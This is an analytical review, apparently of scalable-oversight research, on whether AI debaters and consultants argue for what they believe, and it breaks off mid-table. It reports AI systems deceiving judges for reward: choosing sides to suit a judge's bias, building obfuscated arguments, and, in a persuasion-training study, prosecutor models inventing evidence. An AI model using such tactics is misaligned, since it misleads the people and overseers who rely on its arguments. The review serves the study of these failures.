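Roger's point about the consultant's imperfect model of the judge does answer the objection, because a consultant with an imperfect model has a reason to argue for the truth even where the wrong answer would earn more. If the consultant in the example can't tell the two kinds of question apart, it expects 0.72 for the correct side and 0.54 for the incorrect side on every question, so it always argues for the correct side. The consultant in Roger's noise model does the same when it can't foresee the judge's reactions.

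This holds even if the consultant has some idea of which way the judge leans. With the numbers in the example, arguing for the wrong answer helps the consultant only when it is more than 50% sure that the judge leans the wrong way. Suppose it can tell which way the judge leans with 80% accuracy. Out of 100 questions, it flags 16 of the 20 where the judge leans the wrong way, but also 16 of the other 80. The judge is then equally likely to lean either way on a flagged question, so the consultant gains nothing by switching sides.

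This protection disappears abruptly above 80% accuracy. A consultant that sorts questions with 90% accuracy flags 18 of the 20 and 8 of the other 80, and gets more reward by arguing for the wrong answer on all 26. It argues against its belief more often than a consultant with a perfect model of the judge would, because it also switches sides on the 8 questions where arguing for the truth would have done better.

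Whether Roger's answer holds therefore depends on how well training teaches the consultant to predict the judge. Roger doubts that best-of-N is a realistic test of this, but Khan, in a separate exchange about his own debate experiments, called best-of-N a very good approximation of what RL does. If Khan is right, the consultant may learn to predict the judge. Some models can already use a judge's leaning without such training if they are told about it. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) found in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* that prompted models often chose the side that suited a description of the judge, in both consultancy and debate.

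Developers might try to keep the consultant from learning how the judge thinks. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, from a contest for ways to get AIs to report what they know, describe a related strategy against "human simulators", AIs that answer questions by working out what a person would believe. Such an AI must contain something like a model of that person, so developers could train it to answer in a way that is of no use for predicting human beliefs. The drawback for a consultant is that knowing what the judge understands and tends to get wrong also helps it explain a true answer.

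## The case that an opponent is what makes the believed side the better choice

A lone consultant that knows what its judge gets wrong can get more reward by arguing for the wrong answer, because nobody points out the flaw. Debate adds an opponent who can win by pointing it out. Irving and colleagues based their 2018 proposal on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treated this as an empirical claim that could hold for some questions and judges but not others. Where it holds, they hoped both debaters would tell the truth as convincingly as possible in every Nash equilibrium, meaning every pair of strategies where neither debater could do better by changing only its own.

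### What a rebuttal does to the choice of side

Any argument for a false answer must contain a false statement, a bad inference or a misleading omission. The opponent is usually a copy of the same model, so it knows just as much. Only one debater can win, so the opponent gains by showing the judge the flaw. A debater that picks the false side should therefore expect to lose whenever a copy of itself could find the flaw and explain it.

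The same reasoning applies to belief, because a debater can only use its beliefs to pick a side, and its copy shares them. It should expect a more damaging attack if it defends the answer it believes is wrong. If both copies share a mistaken belief, this incentive leads them to defend the mistake.

Irving and colleagues imagine two debaters advising someone on where to go on holiday. One proposes Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer and would win if the debate stopped there. The first debater replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until neither debater has a reply that would change the judge's mind. A debater needs to expose only one flaw to win, even if the opponent's other arguments go unanswered. Competitive debates between people don't work this way, so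 judges would need instructions to apply this rule.

Suppose a judge who hears a lone consultant accepts the true answer 70% of the time and the false one 80% of the time, so the consultant does better by arguing for the false answer. Now suppose two debaters defend opposite answers before the same judge. If the flaw in the case for the false answer stays hidden, the false answer wins 60% of the time, a figure that already includes the effect of any bogus objections to the true answer. If the opponent exposes the flaw, the false answer wins only 10% of the time. When the opponent exposes it in 70% of debates, the false answer wins 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 10% = 25% of all debates.

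More generally, let *q* be the chance that the rebuttal succeeds, *w* the false side's win rate when the rebuttal fails, and *v* its win rate when the rebuttal succeeds. The false side wins with probability *w* − *q*(*w* − *v*). This is below one half when *q* is greater than (*w* − ½)/(*w* − *v*), which is 20% in the example. The table gives this threshold for other judges.

| False side's win rate if the flaw stays hidden | False side's win rate after a successful rebuttal | Break-even chance of a successful rebuttal |
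|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 20% |
| 80% | 10% | 43% |
| 95% | 10% | 53% |
| 80% | 40% | 75% |
| 80% | 50% or more | None: truth never has the advantage |

An opponent whose rebuttals often fail can still make the truth the better choice, provided the judge listens when one succeeds. Irving and colleagues worried that judges might not listen. People tend to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, and a rebuttal may rest on premises that both debaters accept but the judge doesn't. A judge who stubbornly favours the wrong answer therefore hurts debate as well as consultancy.

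"AI Safety via Debate" describes a small experiment in which two debaters saw a handwritten digit and took turns revealing pixels, six in total, to an image classifier that acted as judge. One debater had to name the true digit and the other a false one. The judge was 59.4% accurate with six random pixels and 88.9% accurate with six pixels from the debate. The debaters chose their moves by searching against the actual judge, so they could predict its reactions very well. That knowledge can make a lone consultant much less truthful, but in these debates the truth still usually won.

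On the other 11% of images, a debater free to choose its answer would have done better to lie. The successful lies followed a pattern, with the judge readily mistaking a 5 for an 8 or a 4 for a 9, so a debater could learn when lying would work.

### Which debaters may choose

In assigned debate, each debater defends an answer it believes is wrong in about half of its debates. It learns from the reward to argue well for either side, but not which side to choose. Irving and colleagues preferred to let both debaters choose, partly because they did not want to train an AI specifically to deceive.

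But assigning sides does keep debaters in practice at exposing lies. Irving and colleagues describe a cycle in which two debaters learn to be honest and forget how to expose lies, and then one starts lying again and wins for a while. In the example above, the lying resumes once *q* falls below 20%. In assigned debate, one side always has to defend the false answer, so its opponent always has lies to refute.

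In open debate, the protagonist does best by picking the side it believes if it expects that side to win more than half the time. The overseers can then infer what it believes from its choice.

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) analyses a game in which a proposer picks one of two answers and a responder attacks it. If both know exactly how the judge decides, the proposer does best by always picking the true answer. This result assumes a judge for whom only the true answer has a case that can survive every possible reply. Under that assumption, the proposer can use its knowledge of the judge to find the true answer.

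Debaters in training have to learn how the judge decides, and they may fail to. Lechner and colleagues found problems on which rival debaters never learn the true answers, although two cooperating debaters would learn them after a limited number of mistakes. Wrong verdicts can also make learning much harder. For some problems that the best learner masters after *d* mistakes, *k* wrong verdicts force every learner to make a number of mistakes proportional to *d* × *k*. An opponent can therefore make the truth the winning choice without ensuring that debaters learn it in training.

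In fully open debate, both debaters may pick the answer the judge already favours. The table shows how often a debater wins in the earlier example, where the false side wins 25% of debates against the true side. Debaters who pick the same answer are assumed to win half the time each.

| The debater's choice | Opponent picks the true answer | Opponent picks the false answer |
|---|---|---|
| True answer | 50% | 75% |
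| False answer | 25% | 50% |

If both debaters settle on a false answer that the judge favours, either one can raise its win rate from 50% to 75% by switching to the truth. Agreeing to keep lying would not increase their combined wins, because every win for one is a loss for the other. Rewarding both debaters when both seem honest would let them gain from telling the same lie, so Irving and colleagues decided against it.

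The incentive to switch disappears at the same break-even point as before. If the rebuttal succeeds only 10% of the time, the false side wins 55% of debates against the truth, so in fully open debate both debaters do better by picking the false side, and the judge hears nobody defend the true answer. Assigned debate would still produce the right verdict 45% of the time. If the rebuttal succeeds 70% of the time, both debaters in fully open debate pick the true answer and the verdict is always right, compared with 75% of the time in assigned debate.

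*Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) reaches a similar result in a model where debaters only add evidence for their own answers and never rebut each other. Suppose the judge starts 90% sure of the wrong answer. Each piece of evidence for the wrong answer adds 1 to that answer's score on a logarithmic scale, while each piece for the true answer adds 1.1. A lone AI that may present only one piece can't overcome the judge's initial belief, so it argues for the wrong answer. In a debate, the true side gains 0.1 per round and needs to make up ln 9, or about 2.2, so it wins after 22 rounds.

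If the debate is at least that long, two debaters who choose their answers in turn both pick the true one, even if they slightly prefer that the judge be wrong, because whoever picked the wrong answer would lose the debate. Since they agree, they never have to hold it. But if the wrong answer is easier to support with evidence, both pick that one, even if they slightly prefer that the judge be right.

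Sornwanee's result depends on the number of debaters as well as on the truth being easier to support. Adding a third debater can undo it. Two debaters on the same side can present more evidence than one, so they win whether or not they are right. Each debater then wants to be in the majority, and a slight preference for misleading the judge is enough for all three to choose the wrong answer.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

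Even an opponent who knows that an answer is false may be unable to say where the argument for it goes wrong. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates in which people argued over physics questions before human judges. It found that a dishonest debater could often construct an obfuscated argument, a long argument with a few flaws that neither debater can locate, although both know the conclusion is false.

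One example uses RSA-2048, a very large number that nobody is known to have factored. A quick test proves that it has smaller factors without revealing what they are. A dishonest debater can deny this by making two claims, that there are no such factors below some number *X* and that there are none above it. The opponent knows that at least one claim is false but can't tell which without factoring the number. If the opponent guesses, the dishonest debater can divide the chosen range again.

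Barnes and Christiano think debate could cope with this particular example, because the honest debater might explain why the quick test is easier to check than the search for factors. They were more worried by a general recipe for building such arguments:

1. Start with the answer to defend.
2. Find a supporting claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if it is wrong.
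3. Argue that the supporting claim is true and that it implies the answer.
4. Defend the supporting claim in the same way, and keep going.

After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false premises to support almost anything, even if it doesn't know which premises are false.

The judge can't solve this by distrusting long arguments, because honest ones can be just as long. Whether the argument is honest or not, one debater says that it is very probably sound and the other says that it must contain an error somewhere. When the judge checks a few steps, they are nearly always correct.

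In the payoff example, obfuscation lowers *q*. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one of them is false, an opponent who can check ten at random finds the flaw 1% of the time, far below the 20% needed to make the truth the better choice. The debater then has a reason to defend an answer it believes is false. The believed side may also be hard to defend. Barnes and Christiano think experts can justifiably be 90% sure of many answers without being able to write out an argument that a layperson could check.

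### Protocols that do not require finding the flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) changes the opponent's role. A prover, Alice, chooses an answer and breaks the case for it into smaller claims. An estimator, Bob, gives probabilities for the claims instead of arguing for the opposite answer. Alice then picks a claim whose probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. Her reward increases with the size of the error she identifies.

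Suppose one of five claims is false and neither Alice nor Bob knows which. Bob gives each a 20% chance of being false. Alice will probably pick a true one, for which Bob's estimate is off by 20 percentage points. If she hides the flaw in the same way at the next level, the error shrinks to about 4 points. She earns little because she can't locate the flaw either, so an obfuscated argument no longer wins.

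Alice can still win with a true answer if her argument is stable, which means that small errors in the supporting claims rarely change the conclusion. A number ρ measures how fragile the argument is. If a claim needs most studies to support it and two thirds do, ρ is 4, because a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn it. If the conclusion depends on all of *n* claims being true, ρ is *n*. The definition of stability in the 2025 version of the paper led to an error in its main theorem, which the July 2026 revision corrects.

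With *d* levels of claims, Alice expects to earn at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1) if she is honest, has a stable argument and can answer every claim in it. Whatever strategy she follows, Bob has a reply that limits her average earnings to that amount times the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a small error. She therefore does best by answering almost all questions correctly. But the limit on what she can earn by lying holds only on average across questions, and Bob's reply depends on her strategy.

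The reward for honesty can also be small. If ρ is 4 and there are three levels, the guaranteed reward is only 1/256, while the payoff in the last round can be as large as 1. Training might need many debates to detect such a small advantage. Bob's computation also scales with 2^(3*m*), where *m* is the number of claims at each step. That factor is about 33,000 for five claims and over a billion for ten, so Alice must break her argument into only a few claims at a time.

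*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proves a stronger result for the same kind of stable argument. Its motivating example is an AI that carries out an open-ended social-science project and must follow unwritten rules, such as the one against testing hundreds of subgroups and reporting only the most surprising result. In the debate, Alice breaks her claim into smaller ones and says which are true. Bob can win at once by showing that her argument is too fragile. Otherwise he picks one of the smaller claims at random, favoring those that matter most, and they repeat the process until they reach a claim that a person can judge directly.

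For example, suppose a majority of papers must support a claim and Alice says that two thirds do. If fewer than half actually do, she is lying about at least a quarter of the papers she counts as support. Bob has at least a 25% chance of picking one of these, even though he doesn't know which they are.

An honest Alice with a stable argument always wins, while a false answer loses with probability at least 1/ρ^*d* each time. So if she has a stable argument for the truth, honesty is her best choice on each question, whatever Bob does. With ρ = 4 and three levels (*d* = 3), the minimum probability is 1/64, so it could take about 290 runs to catch a lie with 99% probability. Li and colleagues also prove that any method that can only ask people for judgements needs on the order of ρ^*d* judgements, so a cleverer protocol of this kind could not reduce the number much.

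The incentive can disappear when the only argument for the truth is fragile. Suppose exactly 50 of 99 papers support a claim and the protocol allows ρ to be at most 4. If Alice reports this honestly, she loses, because one mistaken paper would reverse the majority. If she falsely says that 66 papers support the claim, she has a 76% chance of surviving one check. If she says that only 33 do, which reverses the answer, she has a 74% chance. Knowing the true answer therefore gives her almost no reason to argue for it. Enough repeated checks would catch either lie, but they would not help her defend the true answer honestly.

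Even where these proofs apply, developers need to know that training will reach the strategies the proofs describe. In their safety case, Buhl and colleagues offer only the weak evidence that efficient methods exist for solving games small enough to list every strategy. They expect random errors by the judge to average out during training, but systematic errors, such as a bias that many judges share, would remain.

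Buhl and colleagues also point out that an AI may learn some truths from many examples without being able to defend them step by step. In AI research, this could include a sense of which experiment to run next. A debater might also make a false answer look well supported by using the same term in different senses during its argument. When the answer it believes rests on a well-founded hunch and the other answer has a tidy argument, a debater trained to win may have good reason to argue against its belief.

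## Whether true and believed answers are easier to argue

The three views first disagree about an empirical question: whether the truth, or the answer an AI believes, is easier to argue for. Roger expects the truth to have this advantage even when the judge hears only one side, while Khan thinks the advantage may depend on an opponent's reply. Several experiments have compared how well prompted language models argue for each side. None of them used RL to make the models more persuasive, so they show only how convincing the two sides are before such training.

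### A lone consultant and a hidden story

Khan and colleagues ran their experiments between November 2023 and January 2024 with OpenAI and Anthropic models. The consultant could read a science-fiction story, typically about 7,000 tokens (words or parts of words) long, and the judge could not. The team picked questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly, but fewer than half of readers given 45 seconds with the story had. Each question came with the correct answer and the wrong answer that readers found most tempting. A program checked the consultant's quotations and flagged any that did not match the text.

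To make consultants more persuasive without training them, the team generated N arguments and submitted only the highest-scoring one (best-of-N). GPT-4-Turbo scored the arguments without seeing the story and also acted as the judge, so a larger N produced arguments that suited this judge better.

As N grew, consultants convinced the judge more often. They won more often when arguing for the correct answer, but selection raised their win rate more when they argued for the incorrect one. The gap between the two win rates narrowed, and at N = 16 it was the 8 percentage points mentioned earlier. The judge's accuracy fell as well.

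Part of the narrowing follows from arithmetic, so it is weaker evidence against Roger's view than it looks. If a consultant wins 90% of the time, averaged over both sides, the gap can be at most 20 points, with the judge accepting 100% of correct answers and 80% of incorrect ones. The judge's accuracy then can't exceed 60%. If the consultant always wins, the judge's accuracy is 50%, however much easier the truth may be to argue for.

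In *Open consultancy*, Roger expected the gap to grow on the log-odds scale, which has no such ceiling. The table shows how much the choice of scale can matter. In every row the gap is 8 points and the judge's accuracy is 54%.

| Average win rate | Correct side | Incorrect side | Gap in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 54% | 46% | 0.32 |
| 80% | 84% | 76% | 0.51 |
| 90% | 94% | 86% | 0.94 |
| 95% | 99% | 91% | 2.28 |

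The truth's advantage is seven times as large in the last row as in the first, but the judge's accuracy is the same in both.

A consultant that knows exactly how the judge will react picks the same side whether its reward is the judge's probability or the log odds, because a higher probability always means higher log odds. When the consultant is unsure how the judge will react, the choice of scale can change which side it picks. Suppose an argument for the correct answer leaves the judge 99.9% sure of that answer half the time and 30% sure the other half, while an argument for the incorrect answer always leaves the judge 70% sure of that one. The average probability is 65% for the correct answer and 70% for the incorrect one, so a consultant rewarded by probability should argue for the incorrect answer. The average log odds are 3.0 and 0.8, so a consultant rewarded by log odds should argue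 for the correct answer.

The rewards a consultant would get on either scale are hard to infer from these win rates. Win rates measure how often the judge accepted an argument, whereas Roger's procedure rewards the consultant according to how sure the judge is. GPT-4-Turbo's confidence was also unreliable. Khan and colleagues found that in a quarter of cases it reversed its decision when they swapped the positions of the two answers, yet stayed more than 98% confident. Rewards in log odds would give the most weight to these extreme judgements.

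Roger also blamed the low accuracy in consultancy mostly on noise in the judge's verdicts. Khan and colleagues tried to reduce this noise by taking the majority of several verdicts on the same transcript. This raised accuracy by 4 points in debate but lowered it by up to half a point in consultancy. Random variation between verdicts therefore explains little of the low accuracy in consultancy. Noise from the wording of the arguments could still explain it, because the judge read the same wording each time.

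### Quotations and concessions

Correct answers were easier to argue for partly because of the quotation checker. Judges became less accurate in both consultancy and debate when Khan and colleagues removed quotations and left only the models' own arguments. Judges were much more accurate with quotations alone than with the usual mixture. The team pointed out that without checked quotations, a model defending the wrong answer could make up a different story in which that answer was right. So the results apply best to subjects where the judge can trust some of the evidence without trusting the AI.

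A consultant can still mislead the judge with accurate quotations by leaving out the ones that matter. Human judges reached the wrong verdict in 22% of consultancies, and in 74% of these errors they had failed to get the key evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer. More questioning may help a little, since consultants on both sides became less persuasive and accuracy rose when the team ran more rounds with a language-model judge.

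The models' earlier training, which included training for honesty, also made the incorrect side harder to argue. Models assigned a wrong answer often conceded, even when the prompt told them not to. A small change to the wording of the consultant's prompt led to concessions on another 3% of questions. The problem was worse on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects, where a model often admitted the error it had just put into its argument. Khan and colleagues recommended the story questions partly because a long story contains quotations that can support either answer, which makes concessions rarer.

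A concession shows that the model is reluctant to argue for the wrong answer, not that the wrong answer is hard to argue for. RL that rewards winning would probably remove this reluctance quickly. Best-of-N may already have reduced its effect, since an argument that concedes will score badly and is unlikely to reach the judge. That would help explain why the incorrect side gained more as N grew. Khan and colleagues give a related explanation, that stronger selection gives models more opportunity to explore deceptive approaches. If either explanation is right, the gap before selection overstates how much easier the truth would be to argue for after training.

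### Two arguments side by side

Khan and colleagues used Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players, to measure how much debaters gain from arguing the correct side. They rated each model twice, once for its debates on the correct side and once for those on the incorrect side. A debater rated *D* points above its opponent has an expected win rate of 1/(1 + 10^(−*D*/400)), which is 64% for a lead of 100 points and 76% for a lead of 200. Elo is a log-odds scale in different units, so it measures the gap between the two sides the way Roger prefers.

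The researchers made 20 debaters from four models, using best-of-N and a method in which a critic suggests improvements to a draft. Models had higher ratings when they argued for the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for more persuasive debaters. When debaters faced copies of themselves, the judge was also more accurate if the debaters were more persuasive. This accuracy is the correct side's win rate, so in debate the advantage of arguing for the correct answer grew with persuasiveness in both ratings and win rates. In consultancy, the gap in win rates shrank as persuasiveness increased.

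The human judges' mistakes suggest that debaters with the correct answer could have won even more often. In 67% of the debates the judges got wrong, the debater with the correct answer had used the evidence poorly, often by overlooking a quotation that would have settled the question.

Kenton and colleagues repeated the comparison on a wider range of tasks, with five debaters: Google's Gemma 7B, OpenAI's GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro, and Gemini 1.5 Pro with and without choosing the best of four arguments. All five had higher ratings when they argued for the correct answer. This advantage seemed to grow slightly with the debater's skill on tasks where the judge couldn't see the source article, but showed no clear trend on tasks where the judge saw everything the debaters saw.

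Differences in study design may explain this. Kenton and colleagues usually drew the wrong answer at random instead of using the most tempting one. Their judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, could also work out many answers itself on tasks without a hidden article. The advantage of arguing for the truth was clearest on these tasks, so the judge's own knowledge may have produced part of it.

For these ratings, the debaters gave only opening statements and couldn't reply to each other. The truth still had an advantage, so that advantage doesn't depend entirely on rebuttal, which gives Roger some support against Khan. However, the judge could compare two arguments, which a judge in consultancy can't do. Kenton and colleagues also warned that honesty training may have weakened the arguments for the wrong answer.

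### Beliefs on questions with no agreed answer

Those experiments compared correct answers with incorrect ones, without measuring which answer the debater believed. Carro and colleagues wanted to study belief on its own. They take lying to mean defending a claim one believes to be false, whether or not it is false. They therefore used moral dilemmas and contested questions of opinion, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity.

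The researchers measured the models' beliefs before any debate took place. Four models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash) were told to take a clear stance on 300 questions. Each model answered every question five times, in at most 50 words per answer, and its most frequent answer counted as its belief. The researchers then reworded the questions and dropped every one on which any model was inconsistent, which left 145.

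Next they asked each model which side it wanted to defend before a judge. The prompt set the goal of convincing the judge and described a judge whose outlook conflicted with the model's belief. In one example, the model had put duty above retribution, and the prompt described a vindictive judge who favoured vigilante justice. The models often switched to the side that suited the judge. They rarely switched when the prompt set the same goal but did not describe the judge.

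Both results fit the earlier arguments about how much information a consultant has about its judge. But these models had not been rewarded for winning. Without a description of the judge, they may have given their usual answer regardless of what would convince anyone.

Having an opponent had no consistent effect on which side the models chose to argue. With the hostile judge described, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash argued for answers they did not believe more often as lone consultants than as debaters, as one would expect if an opponent makes such answers riskier to defend. The two OpenAI models did so more often as debaters.

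The models then argued before Claude 3.5 Haiku, a weaker model from Anthropic. Each debater had three turns of about 200 words. In simultaneous debates both wrote at the same time, and in sequential debates the second debater could read the first's argument before replying. This gave the second debater a clear advantage in nearly every pairing. The table gives each model's overall Elo rating, which measures how persuasive it was when arguing for either side.

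| Model | Simultaneous debate | Sequential debate |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | +110.7 | +107.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +12.9 | +6.0 |
| GPT-4o | −35.3 | −59.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −88.3 | −53.8 |

Carro and colleagues rated four models separately on debates in which they argued for what they believed and debates in which they argued against it. All four were more persuasive when arguing for what they believed. The size of the difference did not depend on overall skill. In sequential debate, it was fairly small for both o3, the strongest debater, and Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the two weakest. Claude Sonnet 4 almost matched o3 when both argued for what they believed, but fell behind because it did much worse when arguing against its belief.

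Consultants also won more often when they argued for the side they believed, whether they had chosen it or the researchers had assigned it. The effect was strongest for o3 but still visible for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Carro and colleagues had another model, GPT-5-chat, compare pairs of arguments that the same debater had written on the same question, one for its belief and one against. GPT-5-chat tended to rate the argument against the debater's belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence, although the arguments that looked better were not the ones that won. Carro and colleagues suggest a possible explanation from human behavior, which is that lying takes effort and leads people to give more elaborate accounts, but they are unsure whether this applies to AI.

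A simpler explanation for both findings is that the judge already agreed with the debaters' beliefs. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, tended to pick the same side of a question whoever was arguing. On an average question, it did so in 78% of verdicts in consultancy, 86% in sequential debate and 85% in simultaneous debate. Carro and colleagues conclude that its prior beliefs played a substantial role. A side the judge already favours can win with a weaker argument than the other side would need.

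Such agreement is likely. The researchers kept only questions on which all four models were consistent, so many have an answer that few people would dispute. One is whether a judge should take a bribe to let a defendant go, and another is whether a personal trainer should claim certifications he doesn't have. Suppose the debaters and the judge agreed on every question, and the judge picked the shared answer 85% of the time regardless of the arguments. Debaters would then rate about 300 Elo points higher when arguing for their belief than against it, even if the arguments on both sides were equally good.

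For a consultant choosing a side, an advantage that comes from the judge's agreement is as useful as any other. But the side the consultant believes has this advantage only when the judge already shares that belief. On questions where the AI knows something the judge doesn't, the judge may lean towards the other side.

Another difficulty is that the researchers described a judge with a hostile outlook to the debaters, but told the actual judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to be objective and never gave it that outlook. The prompts for the opening arguments repeated the description, so a model might appeal to a desire for revenge that the actual judge had not been given. This probably most weakened the arguments for the side that suited the described judge, which was the side against the model's belief. Some of the apparent advantage of arguing for a believed answer could therefore come from the opposing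 arguments being written for the wrong judge.

It also means that the models that switched sides often made a bad choice. If they were trained on rewards from the actual judge, they would probably learn to ignore the description. To find out whether switching helps when the description is accurate, researchers would need a judge who really holds the hostile views.

All the models had some honesty training, which could have held them back here too. But GPT-5-chat preferred the arguments they wrote against their beliefs, so the training does not seem to have reduced the quality of their writing.

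### Separating truth from belief

The experiments on correct answers may also have measured an advantage for belief, because the debaters usually believed the correct answer. Suppose an answer's chance of convincing the judge rises by *T* percentage points if it is true and by *B* points if the AI believes it. When the AI believes the correct answer, that answer leads by *T* + *B*. When the AI believes the incorrect answer, the correct answer leads by *T* − *B*. If the AI believes the correct answer on a share *p* of questions, the correct answer's average lead is *T* + (2*p* − 1)*B*.

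GPT-4-Turbo answered 92.5% of Khan and colleagues' questions correctly when it could read the story, so the lead they measured for it is roughly *T* + 0.85*B*. A lead of 20 points could come entirely from truth, or almost entirely from belief. The table shows what the AI would gain by arguing for its belief in each case.

| Source of the 20-point lead | AI's belief is right | AI's belief is wrong |
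|---|---|---|
| Truth only (*T* = 20, *B* = 0) | +20 | −20 |
| Mostly belief (*T* = 3, *B* = 20) | +23 | +17 |

If answers are easier to argue because they are true, a mistaken AI would win more often by arguing against its own belief. That would help people catch the AI's mistakes, but its choice of side would no longer reveal what it believes. If answers are easier to argue mostly because the AI believes them, the AI does best to defend its mistakes, and the judge will often accept them.

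An AI usually does not know which of its beliefs are wrong, though, so it has to choose a side based on the average result. Over all questions, arguing for its belief gains it 17 points if the lead comes from the answer being true, and about 23 if it comes mostly from the AI believing the answer. In either case, an AI that is usually right has a reason to argue for what it believes, unless it learns to recognise the questions on which the judge will disagree.

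To tell *T* and *B* apart, researchers would need enough questions that the AI gets wrong to compare with those it gets right. *B* is the average of its gains on the two kinds of question, and *T* is half the difference. Researchers can't make this comparison with Carro and colleagues' questions, which have no agreed correct answers. Kenton and colleagues found that judges accepted wrong answers more often when those answers were the consultant's own direct answers than when the researchers had assigned them without regard to its view. An advantage for belief would produce this result, but the team suspected that the questions the consultant got wrong were also harder for the judges.

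## What reinforcement learning for persuasion does to a single arguer

Prompted models often concede when they have to argue for a wrong answer, and they argue worse when they don't believe what they are defending. Training could remove both handicaps. Several teams have used RL to make a single model more persuasive, with a reward that depends only on how the listener responds. Most assigned the side in advance, so their results show how training changes a model's methods but not which side it would choose. When a model is trained on human approval, it picks its own answer, so this training is the closest existing case to open consultancy trained by RL.

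### A prosecutor that earns reward by moving the juror

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained language models to act as prosecutors in trials from 1674 to 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. They used 1,121 trials for training and kept 100 for testing.

The prosecutor has a numbered list of evidence that the juror, another language model, can't see. It is told to reveal whatever most raises the chance of conviction and to be honest about what it presents. It argues in three rounds, and after each the juror gives the probability that the defendant is guilty. The juror knows that the prosecutor may leave evidence out, but is told that any evidence the prosecutor reveals is true.

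The reward for a trial is

*r* = *μ*₃ − *μ*₀ + 0.1 *r*_f

where *μ*₀ is the juror's probability of guilt at the start, *μ*₃ is its probability after the third round, and *r*_f is a score for writing in the required format. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the defendant was guilty or whether the evidence was real.

The prosecutors were Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, small models with about 4 and 8 billion parameters. The juror was a larger model from the same family. One version of the juror was neutral and started at 50%. The other was sceptical, started at 10%, and had instructions to demand overwhelming proof.

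Over 100 training steps, the average shift in the sceptical juror's belief rose from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller prosecutor and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger one. This juror always started at 0.1, so its final belief averaged 0.96 in both cases. With an average that high, it can have finished at 0.5 or below in at most 8% of trials, so the strength of the real evidence made little difference to who won.

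To see how the prosecutors did this, Wei and colleagues gave the evidence list to the model that played the juror and had it check the arguments for 42 persuasion techniques. The team classed 11 of these as misaligned, including inventing evidence, distorting real evidence, making threats and telling the juror what to conclude. Training raised the number of different misaligned techniques per trial by more than 25%. Against the sceptical juror, invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six.

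In one trial from before 1914, two men were accused of stealing a bag of clothes from a sailor they had invited home. The trained prosecutor cited a handwritten note that it said investigators had recovered, as well as surveillance video from a pub. Neither was in the evidence, and surveillance video did not yet exist. The prosecutor also claimed that only one defendant could get into the room where the bag was found, although according to the evidence the key was on the outside of the door.

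The audit seems fairly reliable. Human reviewers checked 30 transcripts and agreed with 95% of its verdicts on the misaligned techniques. But those transcripts came from untrained models and from models trained with a penalty for using those techniques, so the reviewers did not check its verdicts on the models that invented the most.

The trained prosecutor invented evidence in 73% of trials before the neutral juror and in nearly all trials before the sceptical one. A juror who demands specific, corroborated proof but trusts whatever evidence it hears gives the prosecutor a strong reason to make that proof up. The prosecutor still invented evidence in most trials before the neutral juror, which is closer to Roger's proposal that the judge score each argument as if the side had been picked at random.

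The models also invented more claims in tasks outside the training, where they played a seller persuading someone to view a house or a nutritionist advising a patient. For the larger model, the number of invented claims more than doubled.

Honest methods could also earn reward. Wei and colleagues compared the techniques used in 8,800 transcripts with the juror's final belief, adjusting for differences between cases, models and prompts. Distortion, invention and telling the juror what to believe were among the techniques most strongly associated with a larger shift, but logical argument was also associated with one. These correlations don't establish how much any technique contributed. They do fit the simplest explanation of the results, which is that the arguer was rewarded for convincing the juror whether or not it did so honestly, and training reinforced both kinds of method.

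### Whether the model recognises its own inventions

An invented claim may be a lie or a mistake. To tell these apart, Wei and colleagues collected 100 invented claims from each prosecutor before training, after 50 steps and after 100 steps. They then asked the version of the model from each stage whether the claims about the case were true.

They asked about the claim in two ways. In the direct test, the model saw the case background, the evidence list and the claim, but no trial. In the other test, it saw the trial up to the moment before the invention. The judge then interrupted to ask about the claim, and the prosecutor had to answer truthfully for the record.

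Invented evidence from later in training was easier to recognise, which suggests that it had become more blatant. But the models got worse at recognising it as they trained, accepting more of the same set of claims as real evidence. They also made more errors in the middle of a trial than when asked directly.

Wei and colleagues conclude that some of the inventions are hallucinations, meaning that the model doesn't notice it has made something up. The direct test supports this, because the model had the evidence and no juror to convince. But every claim in these tests was false, so a model that had become more likely to answer "true" to any claim would produce the same results. The mid-trial test is even harder to interpret, because a model trained to win as a prosecutor may stand by a claim that it could recognise as false.

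Roger's argument depends on the consultant being able to tell which answers are true. If training weakens recognition, it undermines that condition, because a consultant that loses track of which evidence is real may also lose track of which side the evidence supports. Weaker recognition would also mean that a model's answer to a direct question, used here to measure its belief, may change during training.

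### Attempts to keep the prosecutor honest

Wei and colleagues then tested several remedies with the sceptical juror. The mildest was guidance, a prompt that defined all 42 techniques and forbade the 11 misaligned ones. A stronger version also trained the prosecutor to imitate clean examples before RL began. To get these examples, the team set aside 200 of the training trials, generated arguments for them and kept 614 transcripts in which the audit found nothing misaligned. The examples came from the prosecutor's original model in one version and from GPT-5.4-mini, an OpenAI model, in the other.

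The team also tried subtracting 0.3 from the RL reward for each misaligned technique the audit found. The table shows how these remedies changed the average number of misaligned techniques per trial.

| Remedy | When measured | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
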